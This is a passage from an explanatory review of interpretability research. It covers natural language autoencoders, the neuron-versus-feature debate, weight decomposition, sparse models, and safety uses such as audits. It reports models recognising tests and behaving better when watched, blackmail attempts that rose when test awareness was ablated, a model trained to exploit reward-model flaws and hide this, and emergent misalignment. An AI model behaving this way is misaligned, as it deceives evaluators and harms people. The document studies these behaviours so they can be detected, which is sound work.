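The reconstructor and the verbaliser improve together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the correct activation is known, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a smaller error. The error term doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries, the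 reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information they expected the activations to hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores on five tests generally rose during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

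They also checked whether the explanations carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

An explanation can also be used to change the model's behaviour. The researchers took an explanation from the "grab it" couplet and replaced its references to rabbits with references to mice. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer Opus 4.6. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

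This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't add the word "odd" or any number. This result is better evidence that the explanation described something that influenced the model's choice.

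### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not, and they later found examples.

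Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether the model recognised it was being tested but didn't say so, since a model might behave better during a test than in real use. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation did. They found signs of awareness on 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data.

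These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If each of a response's 50 explanations had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$. The method can also miss awareness, and in a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the method detected awareness less often than the model's output openly stated it. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests either lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 sets of tests, though some of the differences were within chance variation.

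Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to examine whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They ablated directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the blackmail test. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test therefore seems to have prevented some blackmail, but the model still refused in most cases.

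Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, the agent found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The agent couldn't search the model's training data, and the researchers hadn't used that data to train the autoencoder. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so it retained what the model had learned about these flaws, and its descriptions could have come partly from that rather than only from the activation.

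### Fluent but false descriptions

The explanations often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text the model had read. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

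Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were more reliable about broad themes than specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation correctly identified the subject but named a source the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The researchers therefore use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they test with other methods.

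Another limitation is that each explanation takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so describing every activation in a long conversation is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only a matrix multiplication at each layer, followed by the usual unembedding.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, a supervised counterpart to these autoencoders, in December 2025. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer researchers' questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it recognises that it is being tested. Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, while an autoencoder can learn from any activations. An oracle is more convenient when researchers have a specific question, but the question itself can suggest an answer.

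Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. When the model had received a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. An autoencoder can also produce false claims, but it isn't given a question that might suggest the answer. If its explanation mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

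## Should explanations be built from neurons, features or weights?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all require researchers to train a second network before they can study the first. Researchers accepted this extra step because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable, and that researchers had misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons. He had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project that described every neuron in GPT-2, so he was partly arguing against his own earlier conclusions.

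### The car circuit, read again

The superposition hypothesis grew out of a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that nothing recovers it from that combination of neurons. He considers the pattern ordinary generalisation and composition. He adds that it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

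He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared property and hadn't found one. Researchers can test the new account, since a V detector should also respond to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

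The original case for superposition is much weaker without these examples. But the hypothesis no longer depends on them, because toy networks learn superposition when their features are sparse, and the token directions in real language models overlap.

### Retraining the image model

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made the later layers "overflow". He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He then found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

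He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, rather than mixing more unrelated features. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If networks mixed unrelated features because they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. This is stronger evidence against the shortage explanation than the reinterpretation of old examples, because it tests what happens when neurons become scarce.

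However, "easily interpretable" is an informal standard. A network that classifies photographs may also need far fewer rare features than a language model does, and the features that the toy models stored in superposition were rare ones.

### How a neuron acquires a second meaning

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then to something related to that. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its first and last meanings were unrelated.

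Superposition would produce different combinations. In the toy models, networks tended to combine features that rarely occur together, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings is little help in predicting the others. With recursive generalization, each new meaning is connected to an earlier one. Researchers can look for these connections by watching a neuron throughout training, and Cammarata reports finding them everywhere he has looked, even among the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

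People can find a connection between almost any two concepts after the fact if they allow enough intermediate steps. The "diy" example is convincing because the middle stage is visible in training, but a fair test would also need a rule, set in advance, for which steps count as related.

### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in current language models can fire positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many also respond to a few related things. Some 7% combine two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In the 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the figures don't show how much each difference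 contributed to the gap.

Counting by pole also makes the result look cleaner. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two single-job poles. If 90% of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend heavily on definitions. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, so a lower threshold increases the number of functions attributed to it. An automated tool also assigned it some unrelated functions, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool couldn't detect because it used only earlier text. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of cases didn't look like arbitrary mixtures.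 He advises treating any single score as a rough guide.

### Removing the weak activations

The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

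Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. In each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If this holds in general, a researcher can explain most of what the neurons do without describing their weak and often confusing activations.

Whether 2.9% is small depends on the comparison. Suppose again that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. A model with 2.9% more loss would then have used

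$$1.029^{-20} \approx 0.56$$

times as much computing power. By this measure, the discarded activations are worth nearly half of the model's training. The true cost would be higher still, because some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no amount of training removes.

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If the normal loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. Every token could be slightly worse, or the loss could rise by 5.8 on one token in 100, making the right token about 330 times less probable there. The second case would matter more to anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

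### Does the result hold for other models?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the share of neurons, this little-known group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The table covers the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

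| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs more of them. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported.

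Part of the difference comes from which neurons Goodfire counted. Its model also has a shared expert, which runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Once inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons respond to a narrow range of text partly because they receive a narrow range. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

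These results show that a full explanation of a single prediction would be very long. One short sentence for each of 286,000 neurons would fill several thousand pages. The results don't show that the neurons are unreadable, however. A larger model may use more neurons because it takes more considerations into account, and each neuron could still have a clear role.

### Grouping a neuron's activations by role

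Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different things each neuron does. For each context, they traced which earlier neurons activated the neuron and which later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if the model produces and uses them in similar ways, even in texts on different subjects.

They found that most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, one neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, though the number of modes is usually small.

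Earlier researchers used a different standard. Bricken and colleagues rated a neuron partly on whether the texts that activated it had something in common. Tigges and colleagues treat similarity between texts as secondary, so a neuron could fail the earlier test and pass theirs. Some of the apparent disagreement between work from 2023 and 2026 is therefore about what should count as a neuron's meaning.

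### Testing the descriptions

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- For detection, a model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- For simulation, a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Substituting these predictions for the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
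- For input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the weakest of the three, because a description that is much too broad can still score well against random text. Rare neurons raise another problem. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Then the share of the judge's positive answers that are correct is

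$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Simulation is a stricter test because it must predict the right activation strength at the right token, and it measures the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, so its score doesn't measure how well the description fits weaker ones. Input synthesis tests whether a description works on text that wasn't used to write it, but it shows only that the description fits some of the text that activates the neuron, which could be just one of several kinds.

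Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines, because a capable agent may be able to describe almost any direction if it looks only at the strongest activations. Largely random SAEs had already scored nearly as well as trained ones for interpretability. The neuron descriptions support the claim that neurons are special only to the extent that they outperform descriptions of random directions.

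The explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 in work that Shone and Dunlap cite. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) applies this concern to Goodfire's results. Safety researchers want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where researchers most need them. The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

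Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to results from other groups, some of which predate Goodfire's own.

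### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, had already built circuits from neurons and compared them with circuits built from SAE latents. The test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference $m$ between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, and scored each neuron by

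$$\text{Attr}(k) = \big(a_k(x) - a_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k},$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ is the same sentence with a singular subject. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation changes, and the second is how much the answer depends on it.

An ordinary derivative is unreliable here because it describes only very small changes to a highly nonlinear model. Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's gate while calculating it, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for attribution graphs. Gated neurons also need a correction for double counting. If a neuron's gate receives 3 and its input receives 2, its activation is about 5.7. With the gate partly frozen, the calculation credits the gate and the input with 5.7 each. Halving both makes the credit add up to the activation. The method, called RelP,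 needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

To test a circuit, they kept its neurons and mean-ablated all the others. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating those 200 almost removed it. Circuits of the same size made from SAE latents performed about as well. The results were similar when they chose neurons without using the paired sentence $x'$.

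Arora and colleagues also explain why SAEs had looked so much better in earlier comparisons. These often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. Those coordinates have no special meaning, for the same reason that coordinates of the residual stream don't. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output coordinates. The SAEs had therefore beaten a poor representation of the MLP layer, which is little evidence that they are better than neurons.

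They then traced the answer to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The circuit contained 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found similar groups in Claude. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering each group changed the model's top answer, except for the states group.

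The match with Claude is less striking than it seems, because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, based on their descriptions. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The finding that a small circuit is sufficient is stronger, since it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. But even for subject–verb agreement, recovering 80% of the effect took about 100,000 connections between neurons, and the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

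### One contribution, many contexts

Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, accept that a neuron may fire on several unrelated inputs, and ask whether it also adds several unrelated concepts to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

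They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether the same output vector means different things at different layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. When tracing, a researcher who knows what a neuron adds therefore doesn't have to reinterpret it at each later layer.

This evidence fits the "John" neuron well, since its two subjects call for the same word. It is less informative about neurons whose contributions are unrelated to words. The lens can identify only single-token concepts, so a neuron that marks the end of a clause or redirects attention could have several roles that the lens would miss.

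### Superposition between neurons

Neurons can be clean even if a model uses superposition, because superposition can occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this position for well-trained models that are close to full capacity. A larger network wouldn't need to compress its features.

One reason is that the residual stream has much more to carry. The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 MLP neurons, all writing to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, which makes 192 output vectors per dimension. Even if every neuron had only one meaning, most of these vectors would have to overlap.

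Another reason is noise. Neurons already pick up interference when they read the crowded residual stream. If they were also in superposition, they would add more noise and pass it on to the next layer. Constructions by Hänni and colleagues show that a network can correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks that doing so probably takes more resources than superposition saves. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about what training tends to produce, and a proof of what networks can do doesn't settle that.

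If Linsefors is right, researchers could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to read the model's algorithm from its connections. Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, so the weights between them would still include interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes this argument for features in general.

### What labels leave unexplained

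Some critics doubt that better labels would bring researchers much closer to understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

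Hilton's figure is hard to compare with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. A neuron counts towards the 90% if someone can state its main function. To explain a complex behaviour, researchers also need to know how thousands of these functions combine and why attention heads move particular information between positions. For example, a neuron for Texas and a neuron for capitals are easy to label, but the labels don't show whether the model combines the two to name the capital of Texas or has stored the answer directly.

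Cammarata partly agrees. He has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He argues that neurons are a better starting point because researchers can experiment on them without first training a dictionary that leaves out part of the model. Labelled neurons are also becoming easier to obtain. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

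### Decomposing the weights

Neurons and latents both describe activations. A third approach divides up the weights, on the grounds that training produces the weights and they carry out the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It worked on toy models but needed a lot of computing power and careful tuning. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed it later that year with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a method that needs less computing power and is less sensitive to its settings. Goodfire has since developed the approach further.

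The later method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. A single matrix can be split in this way without end, so the method looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. For every input $x$, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance of each piece, $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random factor:

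$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 is scaled by a random factor anywhere from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importance but requires the model's output to stay the same whatever the random factors are. A piece can therefore have low importance only if the model gives the same output when the piece is kept, weakened or removed.

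Splitting weights into pieces also depends on the data, because the weights alone don't determine which pieces are right. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input. One split has a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second. Another has a piece for the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and a piece for $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. In both splits, the pieces add up to $W$ exactly. If the inputs always lie along one of the two coordinate axes, the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If the inputs lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true.

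Its advantage over a transcoder is that the pieces add up to the model's own weights. The procedure also works for attention matrices, which neurons don't cover.

The published tests in both 2025 papers used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, and the second paper's method recovered them more accurately. Linsefors notes that when VPD, a Goodfire method of this type, was applied to a language model, it found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons. If MLP layers computed many more features than they have neurons, we would expect more pieces. However, a decomposition that merged or missed rare mechanisms would also give a low count.

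### Training a model with few connections

Developers could also train models to be easier to read. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Bricken and colleagues had found that making neurons fire rarely didn't stop them being polysemantic, but this method restricts their connections instead.

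The researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one MLP neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. People can follow the whole computation, and the circuit does the task without the rest of the model.

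Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from its opening brackets. This average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted, correctly, that the model would close too few brackets on long lists. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than labelling the circuit's parts.

At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, partly because current chips can't skip zeros efficiently. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Making models larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

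Given that drawback, nobody is likely to replace a leading model with a sparse one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate activations between the two at each layer. In early tests, changing a readable neuron in the sparse model and translating the change produced the expected effect in the dense one. But the difficulty that Cammarata hoped to avoid returns, because the readable circuit is in the sparse model and researchers have to show that the dense one works the same way.

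## Has this research made models safer?

A readable neuron or latent is useful for safety if it helps someone detect or change harmful behaviour better than a simpler method would. Simpler methods include training an ordinary probe on labelled activations to detect a known kind of text, and rewriting the prompt or finetuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) to change what it does. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with these methods, and the SAEs usually performed worse.

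### SAE probes and ordinary probes

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each requiring a yes-or-no judgement about a text. They trained some classifiers on a language model's activations and others on SAE latents computed from those activations. They thought SAEs might help most when the data were poor, so they also tested four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts.

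SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but two equally good methods would each win about half the time by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether having an SAE helps a researcher choose a better classifier. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best classifier, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from a list that also included SAE classifiers. When they compared the two choices on new data, adding SAEs brought no consistent improvement. The SAE latents helped the researchers find bad labels and misleading cues in the datasets, but simpler methods could find these too.

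Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier built from a few readable latents to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details of the training data.

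Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request. No single latent was enough to fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when the researchers trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

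Anthropic had reported a milder version of this result in 2024. It tested classifiers that detect text about biological weapons and found some advantages to using SAE latents, but considered raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice where accuracy matters most.

### Steering, prompting and finetuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. It used hundreds of concepts taken from descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured SAEs.

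They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, as when a model only repeats the concept and ignores the instruction.

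| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning | Not tested | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

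The SAE's detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent. Much of the problem therefore came from descriptions that led to the wrong latent when the dictionary often contained a better one. But a researcher who has labelled examples can train a probe on them and doesn't need the SAE.

The linear probe detected concepts well but was the worst of these methods at steering, so a direction that identifies a concept may be poor at producing it. SAE latents have the same problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later found that choosing latents by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

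Prompting did best, but it is limited as a safety tool because telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably make it behave as it would in real use. Steering can change the relevant activations directly.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic encountered this problem when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

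Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered against this recognition. In its simplest form, the method takes one prompt that suggests a test and one that suggests a real user, records the model's activations on each, and subtracts the difference from later activations:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, so the original figure was misleading.

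Steering can also damage a model, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this work. The later Jacobian lens experiment supports the original interpretation, because ablating a different set of directions also made the same model more likely to attempt blackmail. The 8% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the tests present unusual temptations and the steering only partly suppressed test awareness.

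This is one of the clearest cases of work on a model's internals changing a safety assessment, but it needed very few of the methods of mechanistic interpretability. SAEs did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises tests.

### Finding a planted objective

Steering requires a researcher to know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether four teams of auditors could find out what was wrong with a model without being told. The model, which Lindsey and colleagues later traced, had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this.

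Three teams succeeded. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal its flaws. SAEs were useful because they linked the model's activations to text. An auditor could ask the model about its flaws, see which latents became active as it began to answer, and look up the training text that activated them. Some of that text described the reward models' supposed preferences.

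Auditors could also find evidence without SAEs. They found the same documents by searching the training data for suspicious topics. The model also revealed more when an auditor had it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had been trained to keep the secret only in the assistant's role.

The game shows that SAEs can help people find something unexpected, but it doesn't measure how much they help. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, so either could explain the difference. The training data may have mattered more. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an AI agent the same model without the training data, it usually failed to find the objective. It did better with a natural language autoencoder than with other interpretability tools. These autoencoders also helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where nobody had planted a problem.

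### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Latents have also helped researchers explain emergent misalignment, a problem that simpler tests had already found. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models to write insecure code without warning the user that it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They finetuned GPT-4o on several kinds of bad code and bad advice, and used an SAE to find latents that became more active in the misaligned models. They then steered models with these latents to see which affected the behaviour.

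The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the finetuned models behave better. This suggests that finetuning on bad advice in one subject strengthened a kind of character that the model already represented, rather than teaching it harmful answers to each question separately. Such a character gives bad answers on many subjects.

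The latent could also serve as an early warning. In one set of experiments, it became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were incorrect, a level at which the researchers' behavioural test found no misalignment. A developer who saw this signal could inspect the dataset before training on all of it.

Finetuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour without the SAE. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found a direction for emergent misalignment by taking a single finetuned model's average activations on misaligned responses and subtracting its average on aligned ones. Removing this direction reduced misalignment even in models finetuned on other data. This method would have been enough to control the behaviour, but unlike the SAE, it didn't provide examples of villains' speech to suggest what the direction meant.

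### Neurons as detectors

In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do these jobs without extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using the text that activated them, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the Jacobian lens assigned to their output vectors.

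The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the earlier comparisons with SAEs. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are most attractive where nobody has collected labelled examples, perhaps because the harm is new.

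Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is easier than comparing SAE latents, because both models already contain the neurons, while an SAE trained on one model may not fit the other. They studied models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment and backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger). The changed neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Finetuning had generally reused functions that neurons already had, which agrees with OpenAI's account of the toxic persona.

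### Removing knowledge or hiding it

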